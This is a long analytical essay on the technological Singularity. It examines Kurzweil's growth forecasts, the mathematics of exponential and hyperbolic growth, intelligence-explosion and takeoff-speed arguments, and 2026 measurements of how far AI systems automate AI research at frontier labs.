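Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of a technology supplies tools for making the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and success attracts money that speeds up progress further. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth because the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

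No single kind of device can sustain exponential growth. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then transistors took over. Kurzweil counts Moore's law as the fifth method to bring exponential growth to computing, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. As each method nears its limit, researchers have more reason to look for a replacement. Stross made much the same argument about stacked S-curves in 2001.

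Kurzweil applies the law well beyond computing. He thinks the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (Steady doubling gives nearer 15,000, but he meant only an order of magnitude.)

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) accepts that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed. He compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very well even though they cannot predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is doubtful, because people, unlike molecules, can respond to forecasts. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, points out that chipmakers adopted Moore's law as their plan and spent vast sums to keep up with it. A trend that people work to maintain may be very regular, but it may also stop once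 it costs too much.

### Why 2045?

Kurzweil bases his date for the Singularity on a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out. He estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second. In the early 2030s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's new machines would then match the computing power of all those brains. Kurzweil doesn't count that as the Singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He puts the Singularity in 2045, when he expects one year's new machines to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains today.

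AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a factor of a billion. It is unclear why doubling the world's thinking power in one year would not already be disruptive, though a billion might serve as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive must surely have happened.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on the second level of exponential growth. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. If computing per dollar doubled once a year and spending stayed the same, those doublings would take from the early 2030s to the early 2060s. For them to be complete by 2045, computers would have to improve about twice as fast.

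So far they have improved more slowly. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a gain of more than 260,000 times. With a doubling every sixteen months, the billion-fold threshold would be reached in the early 2070s. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he described the trend as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is ordinary exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line was curving upwards.

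Kurzweil has nevertheless kept the date. In his 2024 book, he instead measures the Singularity by the growth of individual minds, which people would extend "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers in the cloud. If everyone did this, humanity's total intelligence would grow by a factor of millions, far short of a billion.

Kurzweil's forecasts for AI have done better than the hardware trend behind them. In 1999 he predicted that machines would reach human level by 2029. He recalls a Stanford conference where the experts' average guess was a hundred years, and the AI of 2026 is much closer to his timetable than to theirs. This is partly because developers spent far more on computing and found better methods, so they didn't need computing to get cheaper as fast as he had expected. His forecasts for nanotechnology have slipped. In 2005 he expected it to mature in the 2020s, with cheap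 table-top machines that could make almost any product, but in his 2024 book he expects it to mature in the 2030s. Nordmann warned about this kind of failure when he accused believers of extending Moore's law to fields with no such record. Nordmann's own example was the chip that runs many tests on one drop of blood, producing extra data that doctors can't turn into diagnoses without great advances in pathology and physiology.

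### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil thinks that people will become the superhuman minds that Vinge feared would leave them behind. He expects robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to outside computers during the 2030s. The machine part of each mind will then keep improving while the biological part stays the same, so he expects most thinking to happen eventually in the machine part. He wrote in 2005 that this would come about through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope", rather than a great leap.

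People who take those steps would understand the change as it happened. Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" because we cannot fully grasp the change with our present minds, but he expects people to improve their thinking fast enough to adapt. Moravec had told Vinge much the same in 1982. The change would look like a break in history only to someone who stayed unenhanced.

Kurzweil describes life after the Singularity as mostly pleasant. People live as long as they want, spend much of their time in virtual reality and can change bodies there. Intelligence eventually spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computers. He insists that this civilisation "will remain human", because he defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. But almost any ambitious descendant would meet that definition. These people would be posthuman in the usual sense, since their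 minds and way of life would have little in common with ours.

Whether any particular person survives is a harder question, which Kurzweil approaches through two thought experiments in *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from his book *How to Create a Mind*. In the first, someone scans your brain while you sleep and builds a perfect copy. You would not agree to be disposed of in the morning, so he reasons that the copy must be somebody else. In the second, surgeons replace your brain a small part at a time. You are still you after each operation, and there is never a second person. Because the body already replaces its molecules within months, he concludes that a person is a pattern that persists, like the shape of water in a stream, and that gradual merging preserves it.

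An essay he chose for *celebrating* (2020), a page marking the book's fifteenth anniversary, starts from the same cases and reaches the opposite conclusion. In it, he argues that if someone copies him and then destroys the original, that is the end of him. Gradual replacement also leaves a copy and no original, so it must be the end of him too. He leaves this as an unsolved problem.

Small steps make it hard to say when a person has gone, but they don't prove that the person is still there. Removing sand from a heap one grain at a time eventually eliminates the heap, even though no single step does. The comparison with ordinary cell replacement is also incomplete, because the body replaces its molecules with others that do the same job, whereas Kurzweil wants to add a machine millions of times more capable than the brain. Vinge thought a mind that had grown enough would be more like a descendant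 of the original person. Kurzweil's argument doesn't answer this worry because it addresses replacement, not growth.

Kurzweil promises that machines will look after people who refuse to merge with them. They will seem to be these people's devoted servants, although this will take up only a trivial part of their attention. In an imaginary conversation, he tells a woman called Molly that all life on Earth accounts for less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy, so preserving it would take very few resources. He adds that people today try to preserve the rainforest. "That's just what I was afraid of", she replies. Her fear is reasonable, since having ample resources to preserve something does not make anyone do it.

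Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity says that it will transform life irreversibly, but most of his arguments are about whether the process can be stopped, not whether it can be reversed. He argues that information technology kept improving through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century, and that progress flows around opponents of new techniques like a stream around stones. Merging with machines may be a better reason to expect the change to be permanent, because someone whose mind was nearly all machine could not go back without losing nearly all of it.

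### One equation, several kinds of growth

A single equation shows how different "accelerating" growth can be:

X′ = gXᵠ

X is the size of something, such as an economy or a stock of knowledge, and X′ is how much it increases each year. The number g sets the starting pace, and the exponent φ determines how strongly the present size affects further growth. Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.02, so growth begins at 2 per cent a year whatever the value of φ.

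| φ | First three doublings take | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 100 and 200 years | X gains the same amount every year |
| 0.5 | 41, 59 and 83 years | X keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | 35, 35 and 35 years | Exponential growth, for ever |
| 1.1 | 33, 31 and 29 years | X becomes infinite at year 500 |
| 2 | 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years | X becomes infinite at year 50 |

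With φ = 1, X always grows by 2 per cent a year. With φ = 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to X, to 4 per cent when X reaches 2 and 8 per cent when X reaches 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into fifty years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it has a finite-time singularity. Any φ above 1 produces one, but when φ is only slightly above 1, the singularity is far away and the early decades look almost exponential.

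An exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", where slow growth seems to turn explosive. In 2005 he wrote that the pace of change was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. Someone could have written the same in any other year. If you draw ten years of a quantity that doubles annually, the curve looks flat until about year seven and then shoots upwards. If you draw twenty years, the knee moves to about year seventeen. The knee depends on the scale of the drawing and disappears on a logarithmic scale.

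A special date has to come from something outside the curve. Kurzweil tells of a man whose lake has lily pads that double every few days. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, and returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The lilies grew in the same way throughout, but the lake had an edge for them to reach. If human ability is the equivalent edge in Kurzweil's forecast, machines would reach it in about 2029, and it is hard to see what separates 2045 from the years around it.

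Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, "and then do the same again in only seven". The historian Michael Bess objects, in *Appendix L*, that after fifteen such cycles, about 27 years in the future, a doubling would take roughly eight hours. He is right that this would be absurd, but his figures require every cycle to take half as long as the last, which is hyperbolic growth. If the pace doubles once a decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The blocks keep getting shorter, but only a finite number of them fit before any given date.

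Sandberg found a more serious difficulty in Kurzweil's mathematics. Kurzweil gets double exponential growth by assuming that the resources available for computing grow at a steady rate, whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg could not see why greater knowledge wouldn't also increase those resources. If it did, the model would produce a finite-time singularity. Discussing such models with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil replied that he could find no good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. He suggested that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, which would give a double exponential. But if growth depended on the square of that logarithm, the model would again produce a finite-time singularity. Whether the curve stays smooth therefore depends on a detail that nobody has measured. In practice, growth would reach some physical limit in either case.

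### Fitting the curve to history

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the best-known argument for hyperbolic growth. He assumed that for most of history people lived close to subsistence, so better technology made the population larger rather than richer. He also assumed that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people then make technology advance twice as fast, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which is the case where φ = 2.

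Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, and it held for most of that time. He also compared regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Those that started with more people developed faster, which supports his explanation as well as his curve.

Other researchers had used such curves to predict a date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, whereas the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

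In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found that population, economic output and stock markets pointed to a common critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They also allowed for swings that speed up as the date approaches, like those in some materials about to break. Sandberg reports that they expected an abrupt change of regime at that date, not infinite values, and that they called the end of the present era "irreversible" because any new technology of the familiar kind would only feed the process. That is a reason to think nobody could avoid the change, but the fitted curve ends at the critical date, so it can't show whether the new regime would last.

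In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Robin Hanson fitted the same sort of history without a hyperbola, describing two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The economy grew a few hundredfold in each period before the next one began. On this account, growth has already accelerated abruptly twice, and its rate was roughly constant in between.

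If the pattern continues, a new growth mode might appear within a century. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Applying those ratios to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of between nine and sixteen days, and Hanson's paper mentions "days, not years". His later post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, uses rounder doubling times of a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years, which would put the next one at three to twelve weeks. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* had allowed anything from one month to four years. The estimates vary so much because they are based on just two transitions, and Hanson described the evidence as weak.

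Hanson describes a more sudden change than Kurzweil does. He notes that each past transition took much less time than the economy needed to double under the older growth mode. If that held again, the economy would shift to a new mode within a few years, and people could roughly date the event. But the pattern doesn't indicate what would cause the shift.

### What the fits leave out

World population stopped following the hyperbola in about 1970. It had been growing by about 2 per cent a year and now grows by less than 1 per cent. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, more ideas used to mean more economic output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke in the leading economies from about 1880, when people who grew richer began to have fewer children. Economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900, as the theory predicts. Kremer's equation may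 well have been right about the past, but it no longer holds.

The older data are also very poor. Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC, and estimates of output are even less reliable. Someone who had built such a model commented under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to ordinary argument. He also pointed out that if you allow for random error without specifying how the errors behave, any curve will fit, even the Manhattan skyline.

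Kurzweil's best-known chart plots turning points from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with the time since each event on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. The points fall close to a straight line, and he gets similar lines from fifteen different lists of events. But people remember recent events in much finer detail, which could produce such a line by itself. If you picked events from a million, a hundred thousand, ten thousand and a thousand years ago, the gaps between them would shrink tenfold each time, whatever the real pace of history. Someone making the chart in 1900 could have drawn an equally straight line ending in 1900. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose collection of turning points Kurzweil used, thought an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up.

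Nordmann doubts that technology is accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in rich countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly computers and the contraceptive pill. A reader of the article tried to confirm this from memory but produced a very long list of new things, including mobile phones, pacemakers and GPS. Both lists depend on what each person thought worth including. But Nordmann is right that steady doublings in computing power need not produce steady doublings in how much people's lives change.

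All exponential growth in a finite world must eventually slow down. In the simplest S-shaped curve, growth is proportional both to the present size and to the room left below a ceiling. At first the ceiling hardly matters. If a quantity starts growing by 2 per cent a year, it will still be growing by 1.8 per cent when it reaches a tenth of its maximum, a difference few people could detect in real data. The curve is steepest halfway up, at the inflexion point. Unlike an exponential, an S-shaped curve has this one special point, which some writers call the Singularity.

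Kurzweil accepts that there are limits but calls them "not very limiting". By his figures, a two-pound computer could in principle do ten quadrillion times as much as all human brains combined. That is only 53 doublings, however, and he expects civilisation to use up the solar system's computing capacity within this century. After that, it could grow only by spreading outwards. Sandberg notes that the volume of space within reach increases at most with the cube of time, which is much slower than any exponential. Kurzweil's own forecast is therefore an S-shaped curve with a very high ceiling, and its steepest part would probably come after 2045.

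### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

AI might repair the loop that falling birth rates broke. Richer people no longer have more children, but a richer economy can build more computers, and if these do research as well as people do, more output again means more ideas. Sandberg describes a growth model where this leads to a finite-time singularity even though the human population stays fixed. It happens when existing technology and research equipment together contribute strongly enough to new technology. (Feedback within AI research itself could be faster, since it needs fewer factories.)

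Economists usually call growth explosive when output rises by 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the present rate, which would double the economy in under three years. In an early model of Hanson's, which Sandberg summarises, the economy doubles in months once machines can replace human workers instead of just helping them, because factories can build machine workers as needed, while humans take years to grow up. The transition takes a few years. Wages fall along with the price of computers, so whether people gain depends on whether they keep their share of the capital.

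Several things could slow this down. GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, links investment in computing to the share of work that AI can do, and that share to growth and further investment. It includes adjustment costs, the extra that companies pay to expand very fast, which can turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise.

The work that machines can't do may be a greater obstacle. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work of making something, instantly and at no cost, while people do the rest at their old speed. Output per person can then rise tenfold, but no further. Another tenfold rise would require automating 90 per cent of what is left. Explosive growth would therefore need automation to keep spreading to the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as running clinical trials or getting permission to build a power station. This obstacle would disappear if machines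 could do everything, but until then it makes a gradual rise more likely than a jump.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in final form in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a Singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that growth could keep accelerating if computers and software substituted easily for everything else the economy uses. Capital would then take a rising share of income, and productivity would grow faster and faster. He found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near. His data predate the recent advances in AI, so they can't show whether it is near now. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them and they would detect a smooth acceleration with no obvious starting date.

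Past productivity growth may not even have been exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, tends to rise by a similar amount each year rather than by a similar percentage. This holds across many countries and periods, and professional forecasters' predictions fit the same pattern. In the equation above, it corresponds to φ = 0. People did nearly all the research that drove this growth, so the finding doesn't rule out faster growth once machines do the research. But AI would have to change the way productivity grows, because there is no upward curve in the historical record to extend.

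## The intelligence explosion: months, years or decades

People who expect AI to break with the historical record of growth mostly rely on an argument that needs no historical curve. I. J. Good published it in 1965. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes the passage, which comes down to four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
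2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the fourth step assumes a lot. If each machine improved on its designer by only half as much as its designer had improved on the one before (first by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

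Even if the gains don't shrink, the argument works equally well whether a machine needs an afternoon or a century to design its successor, so we can't use it to estimate how long the explosion would take. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but that estimate covers only when the explosion would start.

### Ten doublings

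The length of an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker or slower to find. Hanson's 1998 example of an imaginary engineer raised the same question of whether ability would grow faster than difficulty.

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold gain, and the first doubling takes twelve months.

| Each doubling takes | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
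|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times as long as the last | 17 hours | 24 months |
| 0.7 times as long | 15 days | 39 months |
| 0.9 times as long | 4.6 months | 6.5 years |
| Exactly as long | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 times as long | 2.4 years | 16 years |
| 1.3 times as long | 10.6 years | 43 years |

Capability increases by the same amount in every row, but the time this takes varies greatly. At 0.7, AI takes 33 months to become 32 times as capable, and less than six more to become 1,024 times as capable. If nothing got in the way, the curve would reach a finite-time singularity at month 40. At 1.3, the tenth doubling would probably come more than a working lifetime after the first.

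Nobody could distinguish these futures by the first doubling alone. The second would take about eight months in one and sixteen in the other, but real measurements of AI ability are noisy enough to obscure even that difference.

### Why it might be over in weeks

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a hard takeoff in a 2008 online debate with Hanson. He expected that at some point an AI would "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours it would become far more capable than anything else around.

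Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools, methods and institutions, but the brains doing the work have stayed much the same. An AI that rewrites its own program also improves its ability to make further improvements. He thought such a process should either stall or accelerate rapidly, because a gradual rise would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

He was right about the very long run, but the range of ratios that would produce a change lasting years or decades is wider than he suggested. In the example above, any ratio between about 0.67 and 1.23 spreads the ten doublings over three to thirty years, and a thousandfold gain would transform the world long before the very long run arrived. A better objection would be to the assumption that the first doubling takes a year. If it took twelve days, the ten doublings in the 0.7 row would take 39 days. Yudkowsky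 had a reason to expect a fast first doubling, since a program that finds a better algorithm can start using it at once, on computers that already exist.

He also argued from evolution that an AI might go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little warning. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built to a similar plan, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans worked out how to reach the Moon. If a small change in design made that much difference in brains, it might do the same in an AI.

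Paul Christiano, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that the jump in ability from apes to humans doesn't show that AI will advance as suddenly. Natural selection favoured apes that survived and reproduced, and for most of that history skill at science or engineering didn't help them do either. The jump came when evolution began to favour abilities it had previously neglected. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities. Christiano therefore expected AI that is mediocre at research to appear, and be put to use, before AI that is brilliant at it. By the time AI could speed up AI research enormously, slightly worse AI would already have sped it up a lot.

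He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. For example, if output grew by 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent in successive years, it would more than double in four years, and the takeoff would be slow even if output then doubled in one year. If growth stayed near 3 per cent until output doubled in a single year, the takeoff would be fast.

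A slow takeoff would still be astonishing by ordinary standards, since the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano had no doubt that change would eventually be very rapid. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much warning people would get from the economy.

The test is clear, but world output is the wrong measure for some purposes. A superintelligence might exist inside one company for months before it affected output, especially if Max More was right that factories and organisations would hold it back. Christiano's point about mediocre versions has held up so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But world output has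 not yet behaved as either man would expect during a takeoff.

### Software, chips and factories

Forethought divides what Good treated as a single activity, machines designing machines, into three feedback loops that would run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and other techniques, and the improved AI looks for more. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although developers can adjust an existing model much faster. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and manufacturers need many months to fit them into their production lines and print them in quantity. In the chip-production loop, robots build chip factories and the whole supply chain behind them, starting with the mines, and a new factory takes years to build.

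The loops would probably start in that order and pile up, so Forethought describes three explosions:

| Type of explosion | What AI has to automate | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 50% | About a trillionfold (10¹²) |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus physical production of chips | About 90% | About 10²³ using energy captured on Earth |

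"Effective computing" combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it. The percentages are rough guesses that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

A software explosion would be the most sudden, because it needs no new hardware, but it is also the least likely to sustain itself and would reach its limits first. A full-stack explosion might begin at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 but eventually become extremely fast, because its limits are so far away. Forethought also considers a bumpy path, in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops take over later. People who lived through that might reasonably disagree about whether it was one sudden Singularity, two gradual ones, or none.

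Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that each doubling of research produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At that rate, in a simple model where research labour is the only input, each doubling of software needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the improved software supplies twice as much labour, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last.

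If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take a little over six years. They would take two and a half years at a value of 3.6, and nearly 18,000 years at 0.4. The estimate is careful, but its range is too wide to show whether the explosion would take years or millennia.

The training delay is a more definite constraint, because a doubling cannot take fifteen days if every improvement needs a three-month training run. Better software might shorten the runs, and some improvements don't need one, but the delay is a good reason to doubt a takeoff of hours. Speed also affects people's ability to respond. An explosion lasting years would leave time for pauses like those AI companies made in 2026, while one lasting days might be over before anyone could organize a response.

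### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument so that each step could be examined separately. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive before long, that it will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, deliberate prevention and anything else that might stop the process.

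Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a Singularity in his sense could easily be a soft takeoff.

His second premise holds only if people reach human-level AI by a method they can extend. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but having more children does not bring anyone closer to superhuman intelligence. If engineers reach AI through programming or training that they can keep improving, the next step looks much easier.

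The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and the gains don't shrink as they did in the earlier example. Twenty-five such steps multiply intelligence more than tenfold. The thesis therefore fills the gap in Good's fourth step, but it doesn't establish how long the process would take, since each step could last a month or a decade.

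Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability seemed to separate someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this comparison samples a single moment, the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to do what he did. Both objections are correct, and the thesis needs better evidence than this comparison.

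### Five objections and what they leave standing

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence. But he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing it is physically possible is not enough. This is a fair objection to the strong version of the hypothesis that he has chosen. It has less force against the prediction of a few doublings beyond human level, which could still be very disruptive. People who are confident that progress will stop soon after human level also need some evidence for their prediction.

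Thorstad's second objection is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it produced less than one. To keep Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry had to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

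The best reply is that all of this is true, but output still grew much faster than effort. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, the same figure that Forethought gives for the computing power a dollar buys. So although ideas got harder to find, progress would have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. The comparison somewhat overstates how much AI could speed up progress, because the effort included factories and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first supply only the thinking.

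Third, bottlenecks limit how much automation can speed up AI research. If nine-tenths of the work is automated, the remaining tenth limits the overall speed-up to tenfold, as it does in the economy. That makes a takeoff of days much less likely, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into one year.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that hardware faces physical limits. Engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. How much these limits matter depends on how far away they are, and Forethought thinks chips could still improve about a millionfold before reaching a basic limit on energy efficiency. That estimate is very uncertain, but the human brain runs on about twenty watts, which at least shows that today's machines are far from the limit on efficient thinking.

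The fifth objection is that exponential growth in computing has tended to produce only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. Circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than its inputs, an intelligence explosion would need impossibly fast growth in computing.

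But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that a player 400 points ahead should score ten times as many points as the opponent, and one 800 points ahead a hundred times as many, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and in 2025 METR offered a candidate. It measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Critics dispute how well that measure carries over to real work. Still, Thorstad's objection shows mainly that "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no agreed meaning, which is a problem for both sides.

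### AI doing AI research in 2026

Until recently nobody could measure the feedback that all these arguments are about. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that public benchmarks measure what a model can do but can't show how much it speeds up the making of the next one. Measuring that speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), staff sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and documents into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy graded the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement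 to full autonomy.

Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

This measures who does the work, and it is hard to infer from that how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. Collaboration with Claude on the rest might add a great deal, or very little if checking takes up the time people save. The rise since February is striking, but a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth has to slow even if research keeps accelerating.

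OpenAI instead measured how often agents succeed, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

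Researchers chose those tasks, and the mix changed over the period. Better models could explain the improvement, but so could better judgement about what to delegate. The improvement might also understate the models' progress, if people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for complex code that runs finished models. This gap is a small example of the bottleneck Thorstad describes. OpenAI had already warned in its September report that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for agent activity, because computing power is limited and the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' effort. The report also found that high-level planning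 made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

This last barrier shows signs of weakening. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they sampled from those behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

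### From faster work to faster progress

Even a good measure of how much faster researchers work would not show how much faster AI progresses as a result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if research labour became about five times faster. By its account, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic implies something like forty. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the same observed productivity gain implies an explosion or a modest improvement.

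METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to try to measure the pace of progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, compared the rate at which Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark score since October 2025 with the rate over the previous year and a half. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

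Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It could not run a controlled experiment, and it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

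This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to work, because it concerns the speed of progress rather than the amount of activity. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has started, because a one-time doubling of the pace would look much the same over one year. Only a further rise in the pace could distinguish the two. Progress has also jumped before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason at length before answering, and people did nearly all of the research behind those models.

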